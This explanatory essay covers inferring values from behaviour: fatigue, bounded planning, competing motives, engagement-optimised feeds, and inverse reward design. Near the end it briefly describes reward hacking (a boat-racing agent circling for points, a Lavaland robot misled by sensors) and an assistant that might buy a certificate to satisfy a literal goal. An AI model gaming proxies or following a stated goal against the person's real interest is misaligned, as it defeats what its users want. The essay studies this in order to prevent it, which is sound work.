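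Most theories of reward define it as whatever animals seek, and then explain behaviour by saying that animals seek reward. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this circularity by defining reward by its effect on the body's stability, which researchers can measure without watching what the animal chooses. They can therefore identify some of the animal's choices as mistakes. Thirsty animals learn to peck a key that puts water in their mouths, but not one that sends the same water straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain estimates what food or drink will do from its taste and feel. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy, so an animal that seeks it has overestimated how much it will help.

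This standard covers only part of what people care about. A hunger striker moves away from her set point on purpose, and nobody would conclude from her blood sugar that she had made a mistake. Finishing an evening course has no set point. The theory does explain why rest could be worth much more to the woman on some evenings than on others, even if the rule that determines its worth stays the same.

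### The evening course, split by workload

Now suppose that an observer knows which evenings followed a light working day and which followed a heavy one. There were ten of each. The woman studied on 7 of the evenings after light days, but on only 1 after heavy days. With β = 1, as before, the inferred value of studying over resting is

ln(7/3) = +0.85 after light days, and
ln(1/9) = −2.20 after heavy days.

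The unrounded difference is 3.04. The earlier estimate of −0.41 described neither kind of evening. It would also have predicted her future behaviour poorly, since it implies she would still study on 40% of evenings if she moved to an easier job, while the split suggests 70%.

With only ten evenings of each kind, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 3.04 runs from about 0.6 to 5.5, and the true value behind the +0.85 could be zero or slightly negative. But if workload made no difference, 8 evenings of study would divide this unevenly between the two kinds only about 2% of the time. The difference is also far too large to be ego depletion of the size that Vohs and colleagues measured. By a standard conversion, it is about 1.7 standard deviations, nearly 30 times their 0.06.

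The data do rule out the explanation that tiredness only makes her choices more random. If she always preferred studying by 0.85, lowering β towards zero would bring her closer to studying half the time, but never below it. For her to study only 1 evening in 10, β would have to be negative, about −2.6.

Two other explanations fit perfectly. In the first, finishing the course matters to her as much as ever and studying is still worth 0.85 more than resting, but fatigue adds a penalty of 3.04 that hinders studying. In the second, there is no such penalty, and on heavy evenings she cares less about the course and more about peace and quiet, so studying is worth 2.20 less than resting. Both predict that she will study on 70% of light evenings and 10% of heavy ones. As the impossibility theorem implies, observing more evenings of the same two kinds would not favour either explanation, because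 fatigue could belong to the planner or to the reward function.

A homeostatic model fits too. Suppose D is the square of her tiredness, an evening's rest reduces her tiredness by one unit, and the value of rest is the resulting fall in D. If she starts at 1 unit on light days and 2.52 units on heavy days, rest is worth 1.00 and 4.04 respectively, which accounts for the whole difference. In this model she wants to avoid exhaustion every evening, and only how tired she is changes.

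An assistant would have to treat these cases differently. If fatigue keeps her from acting on a value she still holds, the assistant should help her overcome it, perhaps by preparing her notes before she gets home. If she has stopped caring about the course for the evening, it should leave her alone. If studying while tired would be unpleasant, she may be right to avoid it, unless tiredness makes her overestimate how unpleasant it would be.

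### Inferring limits that nobody can see

An observer may not know which days were heavy. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer a hidden limit from behaviour alone. They assume that a person plans by a step-by-step procedure and stops after a certain number of steps, her budget, which can differ from one decision to the next. If b is the budget, the probability of an action is

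P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, R, b),

where the sum runs over possible budgets and R is the reward function. The observer looks for the rewards and the budget probabilities that best explain the record. This is practical because the planning procedures they use can stop at any point and still give an answer, so computing the longest plan gives all the shorter ones along the way.

The usual Boltzmann model does not account for how hard the better option is to find. Jacob and colleagues describe someone who walks to her favourite goal in a maze when the route is easy, but settles for a lesser one when the route is complicated. The model cannot explain this difference if the easy and complicated routes are equally long.

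The woman could have a limit of this kind. Suppose the tedium of studying counts as −0.91, as before, and progress that pays off 20 evenings later is worth 1.76 to her tonight. On light days the total is +0.85. If a heavy day leaves her unable to think 20 evenings ahead, the progress drops out and only −0.91 remains. She would then study on 29% of heavy evenings, and the chance of her studying on at most one of ten such evenings would be about 17%. So the record fits a third explanation, in which neither her values nor the unpleasantness of studying has changed.

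Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. It predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered their budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from mistakes about the rewards. That is discouraging for anyone who mainly wants to know what people value, especially since these agents planned exactly as the method assumes.

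With people the gains were tiny. The method predicted 44.17% of moves in human chess games, compared with 43.77% for the best existing method. In a game where one player describes a colour for another to pick out, it did no better overall than the Boltzmann model. The inferred budgets still made sense, because they were larger for stronger chess players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. But chess players nearly all want to win, and Jacob and colleagues learned what positions were worth from a separate set of games before they estimated any budgets, so they did not have to separate an unknown value from an unknown limit. They also studied limits on planning in general and did not measure fatigue.

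### Mistaken beliefs instead of limits

Inverse rational control explains odd behaviour by false beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an animal always does what is best according to its own beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. The observer tries to infer both these beliefs and the animal's rewards. The idea goes back at least to *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), which applied it to animals looking for food.

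Kwon and colleagues first train a neural network to act well for every combination of rewards and beliefs in a chosen family. They then search for the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable. The observer knows where the animal was but not what it perceived, so the program generates many possible perceptions and averages over them. In their test, a firefly blinks on a virtual plain, and the agent has to steer to where the firefly appeared, judging its movement only from the passing ground. The method closely recovered the agent's rewards and beliefs from 500 attempts.

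That agent was a simulation built to be rational in the way the method assumes, so the test could not show whether real animals are rational in that way. Pitkow's *Rational thoughts in neural codes* describes a way to look for the inferred beliefs in neural activity, which could provide an independent check, but the demonstration again used an artificial network.

The woman might believe that she remembers nothing she reads when she is tired. Studying on a heavy evening would then seem to her to bring no progress, and the total would be −0.91, the same as if she could not think far enough ahead. Inverse rational control would attribute her resting to this belief, and if the belief is false, correcting it would help her. But because the method assumes that she is rational, it would look for such a belief even if she had none. It does not allow for someone who knows that studying would be worthwhile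 and still fails to do it.

### Fed and starved worms

Animals cannot explain their behaviour, but researchers can control their inner states, such as hunger. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) kept *C. elegans* roundworms at 20 °C, some with food and some without, and then placed them on a plate that was warmer at one end than the other. Fed worms headed for 20 °C, while starved worms moved away from it.

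Yamaguchi and colleagues tracked each worm's temperature, and how fast it was changing, for an hour. They assumed that a worm tends to carry on in the direction it is going and that changing course costs effort. The probability that it moves from state s to state s′ is then

π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) × exp(v(s′)),

where P describes a worm that drifts without steering, and v is the reward it can expect from s′ onwards, minus the cost of steering. By allowing for drift, they avoid treating every movement as something the worm wanted. Fed worms used both the temperature and its rate of change, either to head for 20 °C or to follow a line of constant temperature. Starved worms used only the temperature itself.

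If Yamaguchi and colleagues had mixed the two groups without recording which worms had eaten, they would have inferred an average preference that described neither group, like the −0.41 for the woman. Separating the groups solved that problem but did not show what the worms were seeking. Starvation may turn a liking for 20 °C into a dislike. Alternatively, worms may always seek food, and those kept at 20 °C without any may have learned to look elsewhere, which would change what they had learned but not what they sought. The comparison does not separate these explanations, because the starved worms were hungry and had also spent time at 20 °C without food. An experimenter could separate them by starving worms at one temperature after feeding them at another.

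Researchers can also disable particular neurons. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fed worms need the heat-sensing AFD neurons to head for 20 °C. This shows how the worms find their way to that temperature but doesn't explain why they go there.

### What extra data would help

For the woman, the first step is to record her state separately from her choices, for instance by noting her working hours, her sleep and when she last ate. An observer who infers her tiredness from the fact that she rested can explain any evening that way. Ideally, something unrelated to the course, such as a work rota drawn by lot, would decide which days were heavy workdays, as the experimenters decided which worms went hungry. Otherwise, heavy workdays might coincide with the course's dullest topics, and the observer would attribute the effect of those topics to fatigue. A similar error may have happened with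 hunger and the parole judges.

A random rota would show whether workload causes the difference, but not whether it does so by making study feel harder, by making the student think less far ahead or by making her care less. To find out, the observer needs choices for which these explanations predict different behaviour. One evening after a heavy day, the college could tell her that she will lose her place unless she presses a button by midnight, which takes almost no effort. If she presses it as readily as she would after a light day, she still cares about finishing, and the effort of studying is the more likely obstacle. If she ignores it, she may care less that evening, or she may not be thinking far enough ahead. A reminder of what the evening's work leads to would help to separate these two explanations, since it should make more difference to someone who isn't thinking about the exam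 than to someone who no longer cares about it.

The observer could also change how hard the studying is, for instance by offering a recorded lecture that teaches the same material as the textbook. If this brought her back to studying on most heavy evenings, much of the 3.04 would be the effort of reading. Paying her to study would measure the total obstacle more directly. A payment worth 2.20 to her should make studying as likely as resting, and one worth 3.04 should bring her back to studying on 7 evenings in 10. But the payment needed would be the same whether the obstacle was effort or a loss of interest.

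Choices she makes in one state about the other are also informative. After a light day, she might pay for a tutor to come on an evening she expects to be hard. This would show that, when rested, she wants to study even when tired. But in Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, people who had just eaten chose for their future selves as if they would not be hungry. She may similarly underestimate, when rested, how exhausted she will be, which is a reason for caution in interpreting such choices.

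An assistant may be able to help without settling all this. The explanations differ about heavy evenings, but in all of them studying ranks above resting on evenings after light days. The assistant could offer to move her study sessions to those evenings, and if it has misread her, the offer does her little harm.

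## Competing motives within one person

The explanations of the woman's tired evenings all gave her a single reward function, even if fatigue changed it or interfered with her acting on it. Some psychologists and economists doubt that a person has only one. They think behaviour results from a contest or a bargain between conflicting motives. If they are right, an observer who fits one reward function to her record may mistake a compromise between her motives for something she values.

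### Bargaining with a future self

George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, thinks the parties to the bargain are the same person at different times. Because people discount hyperbolically, the woman may plan to study next week and then prefer to rest when the evening comes. On any one evening, she does best by resting now and studying on all the others, but if she reasons like this every evening, she never finishes the course. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the others down, but all of them lose if everyone does so.

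The way out, in his account, is for her to treat tonight as a test case. If she expects to do on later evenings whatever she does tonight, she is choosing between two whole series of evenings, which Ainslie calls bundling. The earlier figures show how this could work. With k = 1, the tedium of an evening's study counts as 0.91 when it is immediate, and the progress is worth 10.5 when it pays off 20 evenings later. If tonight's choice settles n evenings in a row, studying on all of them is worth

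Σ [10.5/(21 + j) − 0.91/(1 + j)],

where j runs from 0 to n − 1. The total is −0.41 for one evening, −0.02 for four and +0.21 for five, so she studies if she bundles at least five evenings. Bundling helps because the tedium of later evenings shrinks quickly with distance, while the progress is already so far away that a few more evenings make little difference. An ordinary discount factor would shrink both at the same rate, and the total would stay negative however many evenings she bundled.

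Her rewards and her impatience are the same whether or not she bundles her evenings. An observer who saw her begin to study regularly might conclude that she had come to value the course more, when she had only stopped considering each evening separately. After a few lapses, studying tonight no longer seems to predict much about next week, so she considers the evening by itself again and rests. Lapses would therefore come in runs. She might also preserve the rule by finding an exception, such as a birthday, and this post hoc reason for resting would help her study the next day.

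Experiments support parts of this theory. In 1974 Ainslie showed that some pigeons learned to peck a key that committed them to a larger, later reward before a smaller, sooner one could tempt them. In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) let rats choose between sugar water at once and sugar water after three seconds. The rats tolerated the delay better when rewards were bundled, so that each lever press brought the chosen reward three times in a row. Stein and Madden, in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, describe bundling as a known way to make larger, later rewards more attractive.

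There is less evidence from people. In *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018), 230 people chose between a smaller sum of money and a larger one 28 days later. Some made one such choice, while others made two or three together, for different dates. In the statistical model, a constant discount rate described about 30% of single choices. The share was 44 percentage points higher for bundled choices, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 7 to 82 points. The researchers call this the first valid evidence of bundling in humans. They reject two earlier experiments. In one of these, the instructions told some participants that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time.

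These results suggest that people become more patient when they consider choices together. They don't show that successive selves bargain with each other, because a person could notice that the larger sums add up. On his website, Picoeconomics, Ainslie describes the whole model as "only partially tested".

### Drives that bid for control

Other models divide a person into drives that all operate at once. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, a 2025 series of blog essays, compares each drive to a thermostat. Hunger, for example, measures how far the body is from a target, and the larger the gap, the more votes hunger has for actions that should close it. Drives can also vote against actions, as when fear of pain keeps a hand off a hot stove. The person takes the action with the most votes if its total passes a minimum and is far enough above the next highest. On this account, writing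 a term paper is hard because no drive supports it and conscious planning has few votes of its own. The woman might find studying easier if a friend joined the course, since her need for company would then favour it too.

Slime Mold Time Mold present the voting mechanism as speculation, but the idea that the brain must select among competing actions has better support. In 1999 Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suppress most actions and release the one with the strongest signal. Recordings from monkeys fit this proposal, because cells in the basal ganglia that normally suppress eye movements fall quiet just before an eye movement begins. But the recordings don't show that the competing signals represent drives such as loneliness or shame, or that the brain adds them up like votes.

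A single reward function can sometimes describe a person whose drives compete. If the drives' votes for each action are added together, the person takes the action with the highest total. An observer can treat these totals as a reward function that changes with her inner state, much as in the homeostatic model. The result is different if a drive has to divide its votes among the options it favours, a question the essays leave open. Suppose hunger has 100 votes and tiredness has 60. If the woman can either cook or lie down, she cooks. If she can also order a takeaway, and hunger's votes are split equally between the two meals, each meal gets 50 votes and she lies down.

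She has now chosen cooking over lying down and lying down over cooking, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. An observer could still fit her behaviour by treating each menu as a separate situation with its own rewards, but then the rewards inferred from one menu could not be used to predict her choice from the next.

Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s, holds that some parts of a person block whatever once led to pain. A child whose parents punished her for saying no might grow up agreeing to every request, then start avoiding people so that nobody can ask her for anything. An observer would probably infer that she dislikes company. The evidence for this account is mainly what clients report in therapy. A few small trials have tested whether the treatment helps, but it could help even if its account of the mind is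 wrong.

### Willpower as credit

Anna Salamon, in *Ayn Rand's model of "living money"; and an upside of burnout*, treats willpower as credit that a person's conscious planning has with the rest of her mind. Planning spends credit when it makes her do something unappealing, and earns it back with interest if the result satisfies her at a level deeper than words. Someone might force herself through a series of disappointing first dates and recover all the credit when she finds a good long-term relationship. If too many plans bring nothing she enjoys, the credit runs out. Salamon identifies this with burnout, in which a person can hardly do anything that does not already attract her.

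In Salamon's model, unlike the theory of ego depletion, willpower depends on whether earlier efforts paid off. The experiments that found almost no depletion did not vary whether efforts paid off. If the model is right, the woman would find it easier to study after a month in which the course had given her something she enjoyed, even if her workload had not changed.

Nobody appears to have tested this prediction directly. Salamon calls the account an oversimplified toy model and says only that at least a couple of people have found it useful. She thinks burnout makes it easier to learn what attracts someone without any pushing, so a burnt-out person's choices may be evidence of the person's values and not just symptoms. They would reveal only some of those values, because many things people care about, such as raising children, require effort long before they bring any satisfaction.

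### Wanting without liking

The best experimental evidence that motivation has separate parts comes from Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan. In 1989 he and his colleagues destroyed almost all the fibres that supply dopamine, a chemical messenger, to a part of rats' brains involved in starting actions. The rats stopped feeding themselves and had to be fed by tube. Yet when the experimenters put sugar water into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as healthy rats did. They seemed to like the sugar but had no urge to get it.

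Conversely, an animal can pursue a reward more eagerly without seeming to enjoy it more. In 2003 Susana Peciña, Berridge and others studied mutant mice with unusually high levels of dopamine. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster than ordinary mice, with fewer pauses and distractions, but showed no more signs of pleasure when they tasted it. Berridge calls the urge to get a reward "wanting" and the pleasure it gives "liking". People usually want what they like, so it is easy to assume the two are the same.

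A small study from 1991 suggests that people, too, can have one without the other. Richard Lamb and colleagues let five men with a history of heroin addiction press a lever thousands of times for an injection. The men worked for a low dose of morphine that they rated no differently from a placebo, but they did not keep working for the placebo. An observer who inferred rewards from the lever presses would conclude that the men valued an injection whose effects they did not report.

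These findings weaken the inference from "she keeps doing it" to "she enjoys it". They are much less informative about what a person values, since a value need not be an urge or a pleasure. Berridge separates "wanting" in his sense from the ordinary desire for a goal, which depends on a person's beliefs about what will be good for her. The woman's wish to finish her course is an ordinary desire. A dopamine-driven urge might help explain why she reaches for her phone instead of a textbook, but the animal experiments concern sugar, and evenings on a phone may not work the same way.

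### Whether the brain contains agents

Many researchers object that terms such as "part" and "inner self" do not refer to anything in the brain. An inner agent with its own aims and beliefs is almost as complicated as a whole person, so these accounts explain one chooser by supposing several more. It is also too easy to add parts, because a theorist can attribute any unexpected choice to one that nobody had noticed, just as an observer can fit any behaviour by changing the planner.

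Brain imaging studies have produced conflicting evidence about whether a person contains separate competing agents. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people as they chose between smaller, sooner and larger, later payments. Some areas linked to emotion were more active when one of the payments was immediate, while areas linked to deliberation were active in all the choices. The researchers concluded that two systems compete. Three years later, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found that activity in several of the same emotional areas tracked how much each person valued a payment at any delay, which suggests one common scale of value. In Picoeconomics, Ainslie likewise holds that different brain areas evaluate rewards consistently, and he attributes the division within a person to time.

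In a 2020 article, Joseph Cesario and colleagues object on evolutionary grounds to the popular picture of a thinking human who struggles to control an inner animal. They point out that all vertebrates have the same basic brain regions and that the older parts of the brain went on evolving, so mammals did not evolve by adding a rational layer on top of an older, impulsive brain.

However, the objection applies only to models that depend on the parts being real agents. Someone may keep watching videos because the next one starts automatically, whether or not she has seen enough. A habit that does not respond to her reasons for stopping is enough to produce this, without any inner agent. A model with two processes can describe her behaviour well even if both processes use the same brain cells.

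### Longer sessions that leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, build such a model of users of online platforms. They call the impulsive process system 1 and the forward-looking process system 2, and stress that their argument does not depend on what psychologists usually mean by these names. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

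Suppose that the woman spends some of her resting evenings watching short videos. While she is still interested, a video is worth v to her, and watching it costs her W, the worth of what she could do instead. After each video there is a probability q that she is still interested. Once her interest has ended, she gains nothing more but cannot always stop. With probability p, a video is gripping enough that she goes straight on to the next one, a property the model calls moreishness. Her average number of videos is

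T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and her average net benefit, as system 2 judges it, is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos she wanted to see and the second covers the ones she watched because she did not stop. If S would be negative, system 2 never opens the app. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| The feed | q | p | Videos per session | Net benefit |
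|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Is harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Is harder still to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Is too hard to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the feeds raise a user's average session from 5 videos to 9. One nearly doubles her benefit and the other cuts it by 40%. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If the platform keeps making its videos harder to stop watching, sessions get longer until her benefit reaches zero, and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

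Moreishness is not always bad. Gripping videos may also be better, so suppose that v rises with p, from 3 when p is 0 towards 4 as p approaches 1. Her benefit then grows from 10 to about 11.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, and falls after that. A platform that kept raising p until sessions were as long as possible would end up with sessions of about 20 videos, where her benefit is again zero.

Sessions can also be too long without any loss of self-control. If a platform replaces one good instructional video with a long series of mediocre ones, she may willingly watch to the end because she needs the information. With v = 1.5, q = 0.9 and p = 0, she watches 10 videos for a benefit of 5, compared with 5 videos for a benefit of 10 in the original feed.

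The platform could learn more by asking users how long they had meant to stay. In the third row of the table, the woman would say she had meant to watch 5 videos and the record would show 9, and the gap of 4 would reveal the moreishness. The platform could also ask how satisfied people were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the videos are probably both valuable and hard to stop watching. Both methods bring back the problems of self-report, since people may understate how much television they meant to watch.

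The number of visits is behavioural evidence on the same question. In the model, people decide reflectively whether to open the app, and impulse controls only how long they stay. Fewer visits combined with longer sessions would therefore be a warning sign. But many phone users would dispute the assumption about opening the app, because people often do so without deciding to.

### What it costs to steer a feed

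A user who dislikes what her feed has learned from her impulsive choices could try to retrain it by refusing tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worthwhile for her. In the model, system 2 decides whether to accept an item, system 1 determines how long she stays with it, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will keep her longest.

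One of the examples is a person who plays music while she works. Calm music helps her, but songs by her favourite singer distract her and keep her listening for longer, so the service would rather play those. Suppose that a stretch of calm music is worth 10 to her and a stretch of the singer is worth 8. If most listeners are happy with the singer, the service will start with the singer's songs. She can accept them and get 8 every time, or refuse once, get nothing that time, and get 10 every time afterwards. With a discount factor of γ per recommendation, refusing is better if

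10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account. Hers must exceed 5. In general it must exceed

r(b) / [r(b) − r(a)],

where r(b) is her reward from the item she prefers and r(a) is her reward from the tempting one. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5 to her, the horizon would have to exceed 20. Content that is nearly as good as what she wants is therefore the hardest to get rid of. People who do not look far enough ahead accept the tempting item every time, and their behaviour then confirms the algorithm's choice.

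A signal that takes the user a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes steering easier, but it helps less with content that is harder to resist. If the effort of the click counts as 0.5 against her and the singer's songs hold her twice as long as calm music, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.25. If they hold her ten times as long, it falls only to 4.85. The signal lets her keep accepting some of the singer's songs while she teaches the service, but the longer they hold her, the fewer she can accept before they become the service's best option again.

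The analysis is purely theoretical. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how users behave, and acknowledges that both assumptions are simplifications. The first is the more serious problem when people misjudge their own values. For example, a listener who has never noticed that calm music helps her work has no reason to refuse the singer, even if she plans far ahead.

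### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

Some evidence suggests that people use their phones more than they would choose to on reflection. In a 2022 experiment with about 2,000 Americans, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some participants a tool for limiting their own future use of social media and similar apps. These participants cut their use by about 16% over 12 weeks, although they did not have to set any limits. Using the whole experiment, the researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. Unlike the 16% reduction, that estimate relies on their model of habit and temptation.

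Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's algorithm showed people in February 2023 with those they would have seen in chronological order. They asked about 800 users to rate posts from both. The algorithm, which ranked posts by predicted clicks, likes and shares, showed more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Across all kinds of posts, they liked its selection slightly better than the chronological one, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted.

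Milli and colleagues then worked out what a feed would contain if it ranked the same posts by users' stated preferences. It would have less anger and hostility, but possibly fewer posts from the other political side. A person who says she wants a wide range of views might be unhappy with that. Nobody in the study used the alternative feed, so the study can't show whether people would have kept using it.

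Poruz Khambatta and colleagues tested the two approaches in a preregistered online experiment with 6,488 participants, published in 2023. Some participants received recommendations based on what they actually preferred to read, and others based on what they would ideally like to prefer. The second group clicked somewhat less, but felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and said they would be more likely to use the service again.

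The two studies suggest that engagement and stated preference favour different content. They are weaker evidence that stated preference is the better guide, because they mostly measured success by what people reported. A person who wants to see herself as a serious reader has the same motive to request serious articles and to report that she benefited from them. A longer trial could record whether people come back to each feed months later, and whether they choose to keep it when switching takes no effort.

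### Which part speaks for the person

Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's benefit as the user's welfare, a normative assumption that determines the result. In the feed with 9 videos and a benefit of 6, the woman watched 4 more videos than she had meant to, and each reduced her welfare by 1. If her enjoyment of each extra video also counted, at 1.5, those 4 videos would add 2 to her welfare instead of subtracting 4. If the enjoyment counted at two-thirds of its full weight, they would leave her welfare unchanged. A researcher could not determine the right weight from any record of her sessions.

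The usual argument for favouring the reflective part is that it can take the impulsive part into account, but not vice versa. When the woman plans her week, she can allow for the pleasure of an idle evening, but during that evening she does not think about the exam. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. On his view, an addict who takes a drug but wishes that the craving did not move him is acting against his own will, even though the craving is also his. People who pay for a commitment, or lock a phone in a drawer, seem to take the same view of their own impulses.

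But people who reflect carefully often conclude what others expect them to. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and despises himself for failing to do it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck's failure expresses something good in him that his principles leave out. An assistant that sided with his considered judgement would have helped him betray Jim. Similarly, the woman's plan to finish the course could come from a parent's ambition, and her evenings on the sofa could be the only sign that she does not share it.

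A person's reflective side can also exert too much control. Picoeconomics lists side effects of willpower, including rigid rules that make it harder to enjoy the present and blind spots that keep people from noticing their lapses. Salamon thinks that people who drive themselves towards goals they have stopped examining lose touch with some of what they care about. In 2006, Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found that students looking back on a recent winter break tended to regret having worked too little, but that over longer periods people increasingly regretted having enjoyed themselves too little. People can thus reach different judgements on reflection depending on how far back they look, so reflection alone does not determine which judgement to rely on.

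Impulse is no better as the final test of what a person values, since the men who pressed a lever for morphine they could not distinguish from a placebo were also acting on impulse. An observer could instead look for arrangements that a person keeps up when she is free to abandon them. Suppose the woman decides to study on two light evenings a week and watch whatever she likes on the others. If she still does this three months later, without reminders or penalties, and is content with it both when she plans her week and when she is tired, she has not had to override either motive. This would be better evidence of what she values than a single resolution or lapse, though it would not prove that she values the course for its own sake.

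## Using stated goals as imperfect evidence

It takes months to see whether an arrangement lasts, and an assistant program has to act for the woman in the meantime. When she set it up, she wrote "I want the certificate," meaning the one the college awards at the end of the evening course. The assistant could take this literally and pursue the certificate, or ignore it because people often misreport their motives. It could also treat the sentence as a piece of behaviour and work out what she would have to value for writing it to make sense.

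### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for engineers who write reward functions. In its example, Alice builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so her reward function rewards reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. Alice never considered lava, so the value her reward function gives it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight into it.

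Alice's reward function had no penalty for lava, but adding a heavy one would not have changed how the robot drove anywhere she tested it. Its absence is therefore not evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term "proxy" for the function she wrote. They assume that the better a proxy makes the robot behave in the situations the designer had in mind, judged by her true reward function, the more likely she is to choose it.

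Let r be the true reward function, r̃ the proxy, and M the situations the designer had in mind. The probability that she writes r̃ is then

P(r̃ | r, M) ∝ exp(β × E[r | r̃, M]),

where E[r | r̃, M] is the true reward that a robot would earn on average by pursuing the proxy in M. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to the act of writing down a goal, and β measures how good the designer is at it. Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

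P(r | r̃, M) ∝ P(r) × exp(β × E[r | r̃, M]) / Z(r).

P(r) is the starting probability of each reward function, and Z(r) adds up the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. Without Z(r), a reward function that gave every behaviour a very high reward would seem the best explanation of any proxy.

Calculating Z(r) takes a lot of computation because each term requires working out what a robot would do with a different proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two shortcuts. The first is to sample a limited number of proxies. The second is to work out how a robot would behave in M with the proxy Alice wrote, treat that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that trusts its designer more uses a larger β.

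Either way, the proxy is evidence only about what is good in the situations Alice imagined. It doesn't change the relative probabilities of reward functions that would lead to the same behaviour in those situations, so the robot ends up with something like a feasible set with a probability attached to each member.

### Buying the certificate

When the woman wrote her sentence, the only way she knew to get the certificate was to finish the course. Suppose she could have written "I want the certificate" or "I want to learn the subject", and that either could be what she really wants. Either sentence would have led an assistant to help her study. The formula therefore makes the two sentences equally likely whatever she wants, so the assistant can't tell from the one she wrote which goal is hers.

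The assistant then finds a website that sells certificates without any teaching. The two readings now come apart.

| | If she wants the certificate | If she wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the certificate | 1 | 0 |
| Help her study | 0.8 | 1 |

Studying scores 0.8 in the first column because it gets her the certificate but takes up many of her evenings. An assistant that took her stated goal literally would buy the certificate. An assistant that maximised the average score would buy it only if it were more than 5/6 sure that the certificate was all she wanted.

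Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend more caution than this. Averaging over possible reward functions is the same as planning with one average reward function, so it makes no allowance for how uncertain the robot is. They draw a sample of reward functions from the probabilities above and

choose x to maximise the smallest r(x) over all r in the sample.

The worst score for buying is 0 and the worst for studying is 0.8, so a cautious assistant helps her study.

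The assistant could also tell her about the website and ask again. If she still writes "I want the certificate", she does so knowing that a literal assistant would buy one, so her words are now evidence that she wants it. With β = 1, someone who wants the certificate is about twice as likely to write them as someone who wants to learn. With β = 5, they are about 109 times as likely.

A weakness of the cautious rule is that the assistant's choice can change even when the person's preferences stay the same. If the assistant adds 1 to both scores in the right-hand column, she still prefers the same option by the same amount under each reading. But the worst score for buying is now 1, while the worst for studying is still 0.8, so the assistant buys. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that rewards need a common reference point before anyone can compare them this way. The original table implicitly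 used doing nothing, which scores 0 under both readings.

The assistant will choose the option that serves as the reference point unless some alternative is better under every plausible reward function. If buying were the reference point, the assistant would buy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points for their robot, including its starting position and its typical behaviour in training. Typical behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps were much like the training maps. The researchers expect the right reference point to depend on the situation, so somebody has to choose it, and the woman's sentence does not help with that choice.

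### The lava experiments and later work

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They counted how often the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. No training map contained lava, so the weight on the lava indicator made no difference to behaviour in training. The robot therefore treated this weight as unknown and drove round the lava, while a robot that took its stated goal literally drove through it.

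Another version tested reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designer wanted. In a well-known example, a program in a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. In Lavaland, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to the real target, where the readings matched.

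The most realistic version had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's proxy reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When she fitted the proxy directly to the 50 numbers, the robot still avoided lava nearly as well as before. But when she first trained a classifier to label each square as target, dirt or grass, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

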